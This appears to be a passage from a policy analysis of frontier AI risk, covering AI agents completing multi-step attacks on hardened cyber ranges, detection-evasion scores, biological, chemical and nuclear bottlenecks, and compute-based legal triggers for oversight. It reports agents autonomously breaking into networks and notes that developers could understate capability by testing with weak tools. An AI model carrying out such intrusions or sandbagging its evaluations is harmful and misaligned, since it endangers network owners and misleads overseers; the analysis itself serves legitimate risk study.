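The GPT-5.5 result of 2 out of 10 mentioned earlier came from April. With only ten runs per version, chance alone would put the later version of Claude Mythos Preview ahead of the earlier one by at least the observed gap nearly one time in five.

Small gains in reliability have a large effect over a 32-step attack. If every step were equally hard, an agent would need to succeed at each one 96.3% of the time to complete 30% of its runs, and 98.4% of the time to complete 60%. An agent that succeeds on only half its tries can reach 98.4% if it gets six independent tries at each step. With one try per step, it would complete the attack about once in four billion runs. Real tries are not fully independent, but the example shows how much quick feedback can help.

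Zero Energy is a harder test than The Last Ones. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its network has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the models to find. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts, so cost would hardly limit how often someone tried.

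The models also had no internet access, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, so they could not have retrieved a route into the network. Nobody had published one for them to learn in training either. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. This supports the claim more strongly than a successful web search would, because the models produced the missing information themselves. They still had whatever security knowledge they had gained in training, so the test doesn't show what general skill could do without it.

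### How quickly cyber ability is growing

AISI also measures time horizons for shorter, self-contained security tasks. Unlike METR's main measure, these give the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The time horizon would nearly triple in a year at the slower rate and grow almost sixfold at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though as of May AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting change.

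The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The level of the latest horizons is much less certain, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and the two newest models solved nearly all six. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon, so the published figures understate what a user who allows more tokens could get.

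### Whether general training produced these skills

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* suggests that the ability of Anthropic's model to attack systems more likely came from general training. *How scary is Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise concludes that Anthropic mostly made the model better at coding and that its ability to attack systems was a side effect. It also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that his company was finding "similar results" with its own coding model. His remark describes what the model could do but doesn't explain how OpenAI trained it.

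AISI's comparison with METR gives some independent support. From METR's data, AISI calculates that time horizons for software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. We would expect similar growth if one general improvement drove both, but developers could also have improved the two skills separately at similar rates. The skills also overlap, because a programmer who learns to find bugs learns part of how to find security flaws.

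Anthropic (2026) released a later model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. The company therefore treats both dangers as properties of one general model and manages them by controlling who can use which abilities. The shared model doesn't settle where the abilities came from, but it does mean Anthropic could not avoid the danger simply by declining to build a specialist hacking model.

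### What remains hard in a cyber attack

AISI's networks had no security team watching for intruders, but a real attacker usually has to stay hidden long enough to finish. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, measured this ability separately in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the average score rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection.

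These scores suggest that detection is now a bigger obstacle than technical skill, though they aren't probabilities that a real attack would succeed. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, so the two evaluators evidently use the word for different levels of protection.

Zero Energy was also easier for the models because the network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and had some common protections turned off. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency, warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also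 said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is worrying but hard to interpret. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* states that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Attacks may have increased that sharply, or victims may have become more likely to look for AI use and report it. The count also doesn't show how many of the attackers would have succeeded without AI. AISI's tests don't show this either, because they measured what models do alone, not how much they help a human attacker.

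### Biological weapons

For a novice attempting biological work, the weakest premise is that troubleshooting can replace experience. In its trends report, AISI reports that leading models had far surpassed the expert baseline of 38% on its biology questions and were quickly approaching the 48% baseline on its chemistry questions. But AISI cautions that knowledge alone falls far short of the laboratory support that a researcher with a doctorate can give.

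The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that report in December 2025. Its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, makes the stronger claim that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been out of reach. The announcement gives no success rates, and Active Site's trial that year found no significant difference in completion of its core sequence. The claim and the trial result could both be right if models help more with single tasks than with a long series of them. The trial's result for keeping cells alive is some evidence for this.

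A different premise is weakest for someone trying to design something new, who may already have the laboratory skills but lack unreleased measurements. Better general models have not consistently supplied those measurements. The answer for biology therefore depends on the task. General ability already matters a great deal for software and design tools, but scarce data still limits prediction, and nobody has reliable figures for how much the newest models help with physical work.

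Uncertainty is also more dangerous for biology than for most other hazards, because an infectious agent can spread far beyond its first victims. When the possible harm is that large, even a small increase in the chance of a successful attack could matter.

### Chemical weapons

For chemical weapons, the weakest premise is that an attacker can buy or automate the remaining steps, because the harm from a toxic chemical depends on how much of it the attacker has. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, requires member states to declare certain chemicals and facilities and accept inspections.

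Limited access to information has also provided less protection than limited access to materials, since Aum Shinrikyo made sarin without AI. A better model may add little to what chemists in a similarly skilled group already know.

This conclusion is less certain than the nuclear one. Many industrial chemicals have legitimate uses, so they can't be controlled as strictly as weapons material, and the official lists of controlled chemicals need updating as new chemistry develops. There is also no public laboratory trial in chemistry comparable to Active Site's, so confidence that the physical work would stop a novice is based mostly on general experience of how hard such work is.

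### Nuclear weapons and fissile material

Nuclear weapons have the clearest material bottleneck. They need fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and in practice this means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and raising that share to weapons grade takes an industrial plant. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor and then separated in a chemical plant. During the Second World War, the United States spent far more on producing these materials than on designing the bomb.

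Plants that produce fissile material are expensive, take years to build and are hard to hide. Where international safeguards apply, inspectors account for nuclear material and check that nobody has diverted it. An AI model can explain all of this, but its user would still need to obtain the material.

Getting fissile material therefore corresponds to the weak physical stage in case B of the earlier worked example. A group's chance of success can't exceed its chance of getting the material, however good the advice is.

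The cap depends on people continuing to guard the material. A group that stole it, or received it from a state, would have passed the hardest stage, and its knowledge of weapon design would then matter much more. Governments therefore still have a reason to keep weapon designs and test data secret, even though fissile material is the main barrier for most groups.

### How the verdict changes with the actor

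The same AI system can remove a novice's main obstacle and do almost nothing for a government, or the reverse.

| Hazard | Novice | Trained individual or small group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Potentially the largest gain, because an agent can do the technical work | More attacks at lower cost | Mostly greater speed and volume, since expert staff already exist |
| Biological | Uncertain, especially for laboratory work | Probably more useful, because the user can judge and apply advice | Faster design and analysis, with laboratories to test the results |
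| Chemical | Limited by materials and safe handling | Some help with planning and specialist gaps | Little new knowledge, though research may go faster |
| Nuclear | Almost none | Almost none without fissile material | Possible help with engineering and research, but slow construction remains |

In cyber, the novice's gain depends on access to a capable model without effective safeguards. Open-weight models matter because their developers can't monitor or withdraw them after release. AISI found that a recent open-weight model trailed the leading systems by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports a British official estimate that abilities comparable to those seen on Zero Energy may appear in open-weight models in 2027. A novice would still have to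 get into a network and avoid detection, but an agent could help with both.

Trained individuals are the group to watch most closely in biology, because AI may amplify the skill they already have. States have even more skill, so AI may change their chance of success less. It may instead let them attempt harder projects, which would not show up in a measure of success on a fixed task.

Only a state, or a group with a state's help, is likely to have the material and industry needed to use better engineering advice on nuclear weapons. Even then, AI would shorten some stages more than others, because a plant takes time to build and inspectors may notice it.

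### Whether cyber is a useful guide to physical hazards

Cyber could be a misleading model for biological, chemical and nuclear hazards, because those fields mostly lack the conditions that let agents improve so quickly at cyber tasks. Developers can train and test an agent on millions of lines of code and copy a simulated network as often as they like. Laboratory feedback is much slower, and every failed experiment uses up materials.

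Cyber shows how fast a field can change once feedback is easy to get. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI's specialists spent five months designing, building and securing a test range called Zero Energy, and that a model solved it the first time they used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said that "we expected this range to remain a challenge for much longer". The people who build these tests had misjudged the pace by a wide margin, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts that other fields will move slowly.

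How far the reply applies to a field depends on whether feedback there can become cheap. Feedback has already become cheap for some work in biology, such as GPT-5's protein experiments in a robotic laboratory. But models that did well in simulated experiments have done much worse with real equipment, so faster simulation won't help much unless it matches reality. For nuclear weapons, better simulation doesn't produce fissile material. Cyber is therefore a reasonable warning about computer-based biology, a weaker one about laboratory work and a poor guide to nuclear weapons.

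Defenders can also respond to some hazards faster than others. The NCSC now advises organisations to find and fix vulnerabilities within hours, and the same models that people use to attack software can help them do it. Nobody can develop, make and distribute a vaccine that quickly. If feedback in biology became as easy for attackers to get as it is in cyber, defenders would have much less time to respond than the cyber record would lead us to expect.

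## Choosing what should trigger oversight

Regulators can't examine every model and every customer closely, so they need a trigger, meaning a measurable fact that creates a duty such as testing a model or checking a buyer's identity. The best trigger for a hazard depends on whether the danger increases with general capability or still requires particular information or materials.

| Trigger | If the danger follows general ability | If it depends on narrow knowledge or materials | Main cost |
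|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Catches most leading models before anyone has tested them | Misses small specialised models | Cheap to apply, but burdens some large models that pose no special danger |
| General capability score | Also catches able models that took little compute to train | Misses models that are strong only at the dangerous task | Tests go out of date, and results arrive after training |
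| Hazard-specific tests | Catch a model once it can do the tested task | Catch narrow models too, if someone tests them | Expensive, with a separate test for each hazard |
| Access to data or tools | Catches less, because an agent may find or build a substitute | Catches people seeking something they can't replace | Delays legitimate researchers |
| Controls on materials | Catch anyone who needs the material, whatever advice they had | Catch the same people, at what may be their main obstacle | Delays ordinary buyers and does nothing about cyber attacks |

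Hazard-specific tests look like the strongest trigger, but they are too expensive to run on every model. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year and a full set of tests costs $500,000 per model (both figures are invented). Testing them all would cost $500 million, while testing only the 40 largest, those above a compute threshold, would cost $20 million. But if five models are dangerous and one of those falls below the threshold, it would go untested. Controls on data or materials might still stop someone from using that model to cause harm, which is a good reason to have more than one trigger.

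### Compute thresholds in current law

Legislators have mostly chosen training compute as the main trigger. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the state's law on leading AI models, helps explain why. From 2027, California officials must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. They must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on the first two points but less well on the third, because outsiders need the developer's records or a good estimate.

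| Law | Training operations | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Benchmarks or a decision by the European Commission can also bring a model in | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Heavier duties for large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
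| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The EU figure comes from the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text of the Act as of July 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, its term for the most serious class of general-purpose model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider can contest this with evidence about what the model can do. The burden of producing evidence therefore falls on providers whose models exceed the compute threshold, though the final classification can depend on capability.

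The New York figure appears in the amended Act published by the New York State Senate, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* gives the date it takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) covers the Illinois law. California uses the 10²⁶ threshold to determine which developers must look for danger in their models. Developers that cross it must publish a report on each new model, and large developers must also publish a framework that defines their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

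All these laws are limited to general models. California's covers only models trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences would probably fall outside that definition, so lowering the compute threshold would not bring it under the law.

The EU threshold is also becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would keep the rule focused on the leading models. But if training methods have improved, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2026 is probably more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. If the older model deserved scrutiny, the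 newer one does too, even though it is no longer among the leading models.

California's law has the same tension. Its yearly review is meant to keep the definition limited to frontier models, but in the law's opening findings the legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### When public information doesn't count

The California law's definition of catastrophic risk is also relevant to the argument about search tools. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of incident. One of these is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes information that anyone could get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a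 foundation model.

This exclusion is close to O'Brien and colleagues' argument about search tools, and it is hard to apply when an agent combines public facts from many papers. A developer could argue that the exclusion applies, while a regulator could argue that the combined answer has no "substantially similar" public form. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same exclusion in the version from before it was signed.

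### Two numbers in the 2023 executive order

An earlier US rule treated biological models separately. In October 2023 the White House ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was 10²³. The reports had to cover training plans, security and the results of safety tests. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Department of Commerce set its own conditions. President Trump's administration rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

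There are probably two numbers because a specialised model concentrates its training on one subject. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of a language model's training data concerns biological sequences. A run of 10²⁶ operations then uses about 10²³ of them on that material, as many as a 10²³-operation model trained only on biological sequences. The smaller model could be just as good with sequences while using a thousandth of the compute.

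A single training-compute threshold would fit either biological models or language models badly. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss biological models far smaller than the largest language models, while lowering it to 10²³ would cover a huge number of ordinary language models, since EU guidelines use that figure as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

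The lower threshold had a gap because it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. If a developer had spent 40% of a 10²⁵-operation run on sequences, the biological part alone would have used 4 × 10²⁴ operations, 40 times the lower threshold, yet neither threshold would have covered the model. Compute also doesn't measure which sequences a model has learned from, which made a clear difference in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models.

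### Small models far below the line

AlphaFold 2 shows how far below a threshold an important model can be. The estimate by Righetti and colleagues that training it would cost perhaps $50,000 on 2026 hardware is a cost, not a count of operations, but a rough conversion is possible. Assume that a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then $50,000 buys 25,000 hours, or about 3.6 × 10²² operations. At the same price, a developer would reach each threshold after spending roughly:

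- $140,000 for the 10²³ line in the 2023 order
- $14 million for the EU's 10²⁵
- $140 million for the states' 10²⁶

On these assumptions, AlphaFold 2 would fall below even the threshold for biological models, and would use about a 2,800th of the states' figure. It is not a weapon design tool. The example shows only that a model can change a scientific field without coming near a legal threshold, so a dangerous specialised model could also stay well below one.

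Growth in training compute will not close the gap soon. Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for leading biological models is growing two- to fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase from 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations would take about five to ten years. Someone could train a smaller model in the meantime.

### Ability added after the count

Large general models raise a different problem, because they can become more capable without any change in the training compute that regulators measure. A developer can connect a finished model to a browser, a programming environment or a biological tool, and a user can let it work longer or try a problem many times. New tools may have contributed to GPT-5's largest improvement in OpenAI's protein experiment, and a measure of training compute would not have included them.

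Letting an agent work longer can matter as much as giving it tools, as AISI's cyber agents show when they run without a token limit. Removing the limit doesn't change the training compute, so a threshold based on training compute wouldn't reflect the difference.

Training after the main run is easier to count, and the state laws are meant to include it. California's total covers fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour) and other material changes the developer makes. If the main run used 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and later training added 0.2 × 10²⁶, the model would cross the 10²⁶ threshold. But the law still starts from a number of operations, and a small amount of well-chosen training can improve one skill much more than its share of the total suggests.

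This problem arises under the EU guidelines when one company modifies another's model. According to Slaughter and May, the second company counts as a provider in its own right only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't find out the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. This threshold spares thousands of firms that make minor adjustments, but a modification that uses little compute to build one dangerous skill would not trigger new duties under this test either. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that each case still needs its own assessment.

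### Scores and hazard tests

A general capability score would capture much of what a compute count misses, provided evaluators gave the model good tools and enough time. The AI Act already allows benchmarks as evidence that a model has high-impact capabilities. But a developer seeking a low score could test the model with poor tools or a short time limit. Any score used in law would therefore need rules on how hard evaluators must try to bring out the model's capabilities. Like any average, the score would also hide uneven skills.

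The US federal government has chosen a hazard-specific test for cyber attacks. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a basis for mandatory licensing.

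A test of this kind works well for cyber risks, because evaluators can measure the ability directly and catch a dangerous model even if it took little compute to train. It would miss a model that was dangerous only in biology.

The administration has introduced a classified cybersecurity review for frontier AI models, Campus Technology reported in August (*White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass or fail it, and prevents the questions from giving attackers ideas. But developers also can't tell before training whether the designation will apply, and the public can't check whether officials set the level sensibly. IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, points out that the order doesn't specify which factors will decide coverage or how much the government will publish.

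Participation is voluntary, so a well-designed test may still miss the model that matters most. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government can evidently act outside the voluntary process, but developers can't plan for this because nobody has written down what would trigger it.

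### Triggers that don't depend on the model

Controls on data and tools apply when a person requests access, regardless of the size of the model involved. Tiered access to new pathogen data works this way. Righetti and colleagues want developers of powerful biological models to verify users in a similar way. Verification would cover the small models that compute thresholds miss, but only while developers keep those models on their own servers.

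If agents become good at building substitutes, these controls should remain effective longest for data from new experiments. DNA synthesis screening depends even less on what an agent can work out.

Physical controls also have a practical advantage when nobody knows whether the claim is true. Unlike a compute threshold for biology, they don't depend on danger rising with general ability. But regulators have to identify a necessary material correctly and block other ways of getting it.

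### OpenAI's precautionary rating

Most decisions about dangerous capabilities still fall to developers. In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, meaning it might meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The system combined an existing research tool with one that could operate websites, and could also run code and use a person's own files. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* describes the rating as precautionary, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the danger was real.

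A company might have good reason to act without such evidence. If leaving a dangerous system without safeguards would do 100 times as much harm as restricting a safe one, restriction makes sense once the chance that the system is dangerous passes about 1%. The ratio is hard to estimate. An epidemic could do far more than 100 times the harm of inconveniencing biologists, but the inconvenience is certain and affects many people.

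OpenAI worked with biology and security specialists to map how misuse might proceed. They concluded that someone attempting misuse would probably need to return with questions over weeks or months. The company therefore monitored patterns of use as well as single requests, and gave only general answers to some questions with legitimate scientific uses. That finding helps in choosing safeguards, but it doesn't show how much the agent would raise a novice's chance of success. Active Site's trial that summer doesn't show this either, because it tested chat assistance, not agents.

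Outside specialists had tested the system and anyone could read OpenAI's safety report, but outsiders could not see how well the monitoring worked on real accounts. Teran, who advises NTI, lists this as an open question, along with how OpenAI would vet researchers for fuller access and how quickly it could stop a malicious user.

### Anthropic's known and novel weapons

Anthropic separates help with known weapons from help with novel ones. In its 2025 framework, the lower threshold covered help for people with basic technical training who wanted to make or obtain an existing kind of weapon. The higher threshold covered help for much more capable groups, such as a state programme developing a new kind.

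This division fits the evidence on missing information. Search and troubleshooting should help more with known weapons than with novel designs, which may need unreleased measurements. A model could therefore cross the lower threshold long before the higher one, and a single rating for "biological risk" would hide the difference.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. It judged that the model had not reached the higher one. In a planning exercise, people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group, below the fivefold increase that Anthropic had treated as a sign of significant risk. But the comparison group scored about 25%, so if the maximum score was 100%, no model could have produced a fivefold increase. The evidence on novel weapons included an exercise in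 which a single expert probed the model.

Readers could check the arithmetic, but they could not regrade the plans or tell exactly how skilled the participants were. Independent evaluators have more access but little time. METR had only ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September 2026, and METR's main tests don't cover weapons.

State law will open some of this to inspection. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation. The pre-signature Illinois text goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor would see unredacted documents and could not have a financial interest in the company. But the audit would check whether the developer complied with the law and followed its own framework, so a company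 could pass even if its framework set a threshold that no model can reach.
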